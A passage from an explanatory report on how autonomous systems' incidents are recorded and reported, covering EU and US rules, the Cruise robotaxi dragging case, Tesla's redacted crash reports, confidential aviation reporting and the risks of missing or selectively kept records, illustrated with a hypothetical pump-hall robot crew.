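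The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The gravest cases have shorter deadlines, including 10 days for a death. The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later search for causes. The pump-hall crew would benefit from following that rule anyway, by saving a copy of the old software before installing the new filter.

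These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It could therefore require logging for an inspection robot at a waterworks but not for the same robot at a naval base.

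### Drones, ships and weapons

US rules for small drones require the pilot to report an accident within 10 days if it causes serious injury, loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. An international convention requires large ships to carry voyage data recorders, whether or not they have autonomous functions. A code for autonomous cargo ships was to begin as voluntary guidance and become mandatory in 2032, under a timetable that the International Maritime Organization revised in 2025. In defence, the rules are mostly internal policy. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires new testing after certain changes to a system, but it gives the public no right to see incident reports.

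### Where the law requires a record but no learning

The main regimes differ most in what has to happen after somebody has saved the data:

| Regime | What someone must record | How long | Who may read it | What triggers a report | Must the safety argument change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Changes of control, takeover requests, emergencies and collisions | Until new entries overwrite old ones | Depends on national law | Critical incidents | No, but the manufacturer must manage safety gaps |
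| New UN regulation, not yet in force | Safety-relevant driving data | Recorder rules still under revision | Depends partly on national law | In-service monitoring | The safety case must be supported by monitoring in service |
| US Standing General Order | A report on each qualifying crash | No period for logs | NHTSA, and the public apart from confidential parts | Crashes | No, but a defect requires a recall under separate law |
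| Britain's Act, not yet fully in force | Left to later regulations | Left to later regulations | Regulators and inspectors | Left to later regulations | No, but the government can change or withdraw an authorisation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties postponed | Events during the system's life | At least six months for logs | Provider, user organisation and authorities | Serious incidents | The provider must reassess risks using data from operation |

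The recorders required by Regulation 157 and on ships are the clearest examples of records that nobody has to learn from. The owner has to carry the device, but can let it overwrite months of data from routine operation without anyone looking at it. Under the US order, a milder example, a company can comply by sending accurate reports on time, but whether anyone learns from them depends on NHTSA opening an investigation or the company choosing to review them.

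The law can require more, as it does for airlines. International aviation standards, which countries put into effect through their own rules, require airlines that operate large aeroplanes to analyse their routine flight data.

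## What happens when records are incomplete, withheld or feared?

A duty to keep data, or even to analyse it, helps only if the data reaches people who understand it. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, recorded a serious crash in detail, but Cruise took a month to describe the worst part of the crash to the federal regulator in writing.

### The Cruise crash

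On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked late, hit her and ran over her. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together the timing from two reports Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering firm Exponent. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and moved off again about a twentieth of a second later. Its software had classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic. One of its wheels was spinning against the woman, and a check on the wheels made the car stop after it had dragged her about 20 feet.

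The software's conclusion was wrong, but raw footage from a camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. If the car had stored only its own estimates, investigators would have found a record of a side impact followed by a routine manoeuvre.

Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the Cruise robotaxi within five seconds of its hitting a pedestrian, but by then it was already moving again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving again. The assistants would then have had evidence they could act on.

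The software engineer Luu published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, which show how slowly the evidence travelled:

| Evidence | When it existed | Who got it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 3-second video of the collision, with sound | 9:29 pm | Remote assistants, within seconds |
| 14-second video that ends before the dragging | 9:32 pm | Cruise staff and the police, that night |
| Photographs of the scene, including a trail of blood | After 10 pm | In a company database at 2:23 am; staff began opening the files at 5:11 am |
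| 45-second video that includes the dragging | 2:14 am | Staff at 6:28 am, NHTSA at 1:40 pm, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) on 13 October |
| Written description of the dragging | 3:45 am, in an engineer's message to colleagues | NHTSA, on 2 November |

Part of the delay was technical, because the system did not notify anyone that the 45-second video was ready until it had processed all the car's data, more than four hours later. Staff also had a written procedure for incidents but abandoned it as "too manually intensive". More than 200 people joined the online "war room", where they concentrated on correcting news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the first impact.

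It remains unclear who knew about the dragging on the first night. Koopman thinks the remote assistants knew almost at once. None of the employees Quinn Emanuel interviewed said they had known that night. But two assistants had told an earlier internal review that they had seen the woman on the bonnet or the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these statements only after Cruise had laid off staff in December. One assistant then declined an interview and the other didn't reply.

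By 6 am, that doubt was gone. More than 100 people attended a meeting that discussed the dragging. Later that morning, Cruise staff met NHTSA and then the DMV, planning to let the video "speak for itself". An engineer played it over a poor home internet connection, and in the NHTSA meeting it froze or went blank at important moments. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in either meeting. DMV officials later said they had not seen the whole video, while many of the Cruise employees believed they had played all of it.

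That afternoon, the video played properly for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. One of them asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Two of the four Cruise employees present were shocked, because they hadn't known either.

Cruise's first written report to NHTSA did not mention that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian. Before the ten-day update, a paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, "in particular" about the pedestrian. One replied that there was none, referring only to her medical condition. The paralegal thought the reply covered the whole incident and reported no updates. The employee who had set up the reporting system thought the first report should have included the dragging, but had been on holiday at the time.

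The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead regulators (ITS International, *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*), but it criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" (Fortune, 2024). In a Justice Department case in November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, in addition to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

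Learning about the dragging did not require recovering lost data, and NHTSA had the full video within a day. But viewers may not know which seconds of a video matter, so it is a poor substitute for a sentence such as "the car moved again with the woman underneath". When the pump-hall crew reports an event, one named person should state the most serious fact first, in writing, and ask the recipient to confirm it.

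### Tesla's redacted crash reports

Cruise left facts out of its reports. Tesla describes each crash in its reports to NHTSA but asks the agency to keep the descriptions from the public. This led to a dispute in 2026 over two fatal crashes.

On 6 October 2025, a lorry hit a Tesla Model 3 that had stopped in a lane of a Florida motorway, and the Tesla's driver died. The Florida Highway Patrol said it didn't know why the car had stopped. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the crash to one of Tesla's reports by location, car model and time. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) did the same for a crash in Arizona on 31 October 2025, in which a pickup truck hit another stationary Model 3 and the Tesla's driver died.

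Both reports give the car's speed as 0 mph and mark the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". The public copies black out the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's operating domain, though NHTSA can read those fields.

The visible fields don't show that the software caused either death. Electrek suggests that the Florida car may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, but also that the driver may have had a medical emergency while the system held the car. Under the reporting order, "engaged" can mean that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so we can't tell from that word what stopped the car. Tesla's reports indicate that it holds data from the car that could help explain this.

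Tesla gave its usual grounds for secrecy in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter about a separate NHTSA inquiry. It argued that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm by revealing what its software can do, which data its cars capture and how it investigates incidents. In The Washington Post's lawsuit to obtain the redacted fields, Tesla added that rivals could use them to count crashes for each hardware and software version, according to Electrek. The newspaper's lawyers replied that drivers can already see the versions in their own cars, ArenaEV reported.

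The judge mostly sided with Tesla. Mealey's' *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the court let the versions and crash descriptions stay secret, but found that NHTSA had not shown how releasing the operating-domain data would cause harm. The Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) reports that another judge had let other Tesla records stay secret, partly because competitors could combine them with public information.

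These rulings settle whether the secrecy is legal, but they leave open whether it is good for safety. The exemption depends on confidentiality and commercial harm, and the court doesn't weigh these against the information's value to other drivers. Electrek argues that how a car behaved in a fatal crash is a matter of public safety, and that the public, the investigators and the family should have the data.

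The argument over disclosing software versions is the hardest to resolve, because a count of crashes per version would help independent researchers find a bad update but would also help rivals judge Tesla's progress. Without the mileage for each version, the count could mislead both groups.

Crash descriptions seem easier to separate from trade secrets. Tesla could state that a car braked for 3 seconds with no obstacle ahead, or that the driver had stopped responding, without revealing how its software works. An independent investigator can also release such facts. Within weeks of the Texas crash in which a Tesla hit a house, the NTSB published the position of the accelerator pedal, which answered one disputed question.

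The disagreement extends beyond these two crashes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another fatal crash whose report was redacted. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch regulator sealed its own safety review of Tesla's system at the company's request. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that when NHTSA asked 21 questions about Tesla's new Cybercab, the public version of the answers contained no information.

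### How fear changes a supervisor's account

Unlike a company withholding an existing file, a supervisor can withhold information that exists only in their memory, such as having looked away just before the cable appeared.

Supervisors have some reason to fear records. Winfield and colleagues cite a study of "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for failures that they could only partly control. The pump-hall supervisor could easily be blamed in this way. The filter discarded the cable and robot 2 sent its help request at the wrong moment, but the log's clearest evidence is of the supervisor taking 7.9 seconds to react.

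A frightened supervisor can make the record unreliable without lying. They might choose "pressed the button by mistake" as the reason for a takeover, leave out a glance at a phone, or agree with whatever the log shows. Fear can also affect the mission itself, because supervisors may wait longer to take over if managers criticise needless takeovers.

Fear can make safety appear to improve. Suppose supervisors experience 30 near misses a year that no sensor detects, and report 24 of them. After a manager disciplines someone for a near miss, they report only 12. The hall now looks twice as safe on record, although nothing in it has changed. Reviewers can check for this by comparing written reports with takeovers, which the robot logs automatically. If takeovers stay at 100 a year while the reports about them become fewer or shorter, the supervisors have probably become more cautious about what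 they write.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to an airport near Washington, D.C., and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

The US Federal Aviation Administration created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots hesitated to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the system since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send NASA accounts of what went wrong. Analysts may call them for details before removing the names and adding the accounts to a database that anyone can search.

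The FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty for someone who reported the event within 10 days and meets certain other conditions.

This system is part of what safety specialists call a just culture. Under the EU's definition, organisations don't punish people for actions or decisions that fit their training and experience, but they don't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Winfield and colleagues describe a similar separation in airlines and hospitals, where safety teams usually keep what they learn away from line managers and disciplinary processes so that staff will speak openly.

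Denmark provides the best-known evidence that protection brings in more reports. In 2001, it passed a law that gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment. Their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so protection may not explain the whole increase. Controllers may also have started to report minor events that they used to ignore. The figures support the claim that such a system produces more reports, but they don't show that each report is more accurate or that accidents became rarer.

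Voluntary reports can't supply a rate either, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. The pump-hall engineers could use the reports to find new hazards, but they would still need the robots' logs to estimate how often those hazards occur.

### Where protection ends

The main objection to protecting people who file reports is that careless people can escape the consequences. A supervisor could watch films through every shift, report each near miss, and keep the job. Injured people may also never learn what happened if the only account is confidential.

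Aviation's answer is to protect only honest mistakes. The FAA's waiver doesn't apply to deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of qualification, and it isn't available to anyone the FAA has found in violation within the past five years. It waives only the penalty, so investigators can still use radar data, recordings and other witnesses to establish the facts. The operator in Uber's Tempe crash would have failed at least two of these conditions, because there was an accident and because streaming a television show at work is deliberate.

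If one supervisor skips the walk along the route and nobody else ever does, that looks like carelessness. If everyone skips it because the schedule allows no time, punishing one supervisor will only teach the others to tick the box without walking. Investigators often ask whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same in that situation. This test is useful, but the colleagues' habits may themselves be dangerous, so if the answer is yes, the schedule should change.

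If the hall manager who wrote the schedule also decides what counts as negligence, supervisors can't predict how they'll be judged and will say less. The crew should agree on a definition of negligence, and on who will apply it, before anything goes wrong.

The case for confidentiality is weaker for companies than for individuals. A supervisor who fears punishment can hide a brief lapse of attention by not mentioning it, but a carmaker under NHTSA's order must report a crash whether or not the public can read the description. Publication might still lead companies to write vaguer descriptions, but the regulator can ask for more detail and fine them if they refuse.

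### Missing and selected records

Records can also be incomplete when nobody is hiding anything. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) investigated whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving warned drivers when glare or dust blinded its cameras. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period.

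How much missing data matters depends on why it is missing. Suppose the pump-hall robots complete 1,000 missions after route walks, and the crew has logs from 960 of them. In those logs, a robot met a thin object on 6 missions. The safety case allows 10 such missions per 1,000.

| Missing missions with a thin object | Total in 1,000 missions | Within the allowance? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 6 | Yes |
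| 4 of 40 | 10 | Just |
| 40 of 40 | 46 | No |

If the 40 missing logs disappeared at random, the engineers would expect none or perhaps one of those missions to include a thin object, and they could continue without those logs. But if a cable can snag the recorder's plug and cut its power, the missing missions may be the ones with cables. The engineers can do this calculation only if someone noted how many logs were missing.

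When people choose which records to keep, the errors that result depend on what they keep. A crew that saves only the 6 missions with thin objects no longer knows how much its robots ran, and it can't investigate causes properly. If 5 of the 6 missions happened on Mondays, the crew might suspect the contractors who work that day. But the pattern means little if the robots run mostly on Mondays, and the crew can't check that without records of the uneventful missions.

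Keeping only the successes is worse for a safety case because the result looks like strong evidence. In the trials of the new filter, the robot detected the cable on 46 of 50 passes. Suppose an engineer throws out the 4 failures because the battery was low or the cable was swinging. The record would then show 46 successes in 46 passes, which would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the filter misses at most about 6% of cables. But the filter missed 8% in the trials, and batteries run low and cables swing on real missions too. Engineers should write down the grounds for excluding a pass before the trial starts, and keep every excluded pass with the reason.

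### Choosing safeguards

Tamper-evident storage can reveal that someone changed a file, but most of the failures above involved files that nobody had changed. Preventing those failures requires rules about who holds the record, who can read it and who has to pass it on.

| Safeguard | How the pump hall could do it | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Independent custody | The robots send a copy of each log to a safety office outside the crew's control as soon as they dock | The office may not know which minute matters |
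| Access rules | The crew sees the machine log at once, only the reviewer sees the supervisor's private account, and the system records who opened what | Strict rules can delay people who need the data urgently |
| Separate learning and disciplinary channels | The reviewer has no say over pay or discipline, and managers have to rely on other evidence | In a crew of four, everyone can guess who wrote a report |
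| Log of missing data | The crew lists every launch, whether its log arrived and, if not, why | The stated reason may be wrong |

In the Cruise case, a log of who opened each file would have helped investigators more than independent custody, which would have made little difference because Cruise still had its video. More than 100 employees used the database that held the photographs of the scene, but it didn't show who had viewed which picture, so investigators couldn't use it to establish who knew about the dragging.

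For the two stationary Teslas, the main problem is that the manufacturer holds the records. An outside body with full access could publish the cause of each crash and keep the software details confidential. That would give other drivers most of what they need, although they would have to trust the body's judgement about what to withhold.

A small operator should probably start with the log of missing data, because it takes very little work. At the end of each week, someone compares the list of launches with the list of files and asks about any gap while people still remember the mission. Separate channels are harder to set up in a crew of four, but the supervisor could give the private account to a reviewer from another site, who reports the hazards without revealing what the supervisor confessed.
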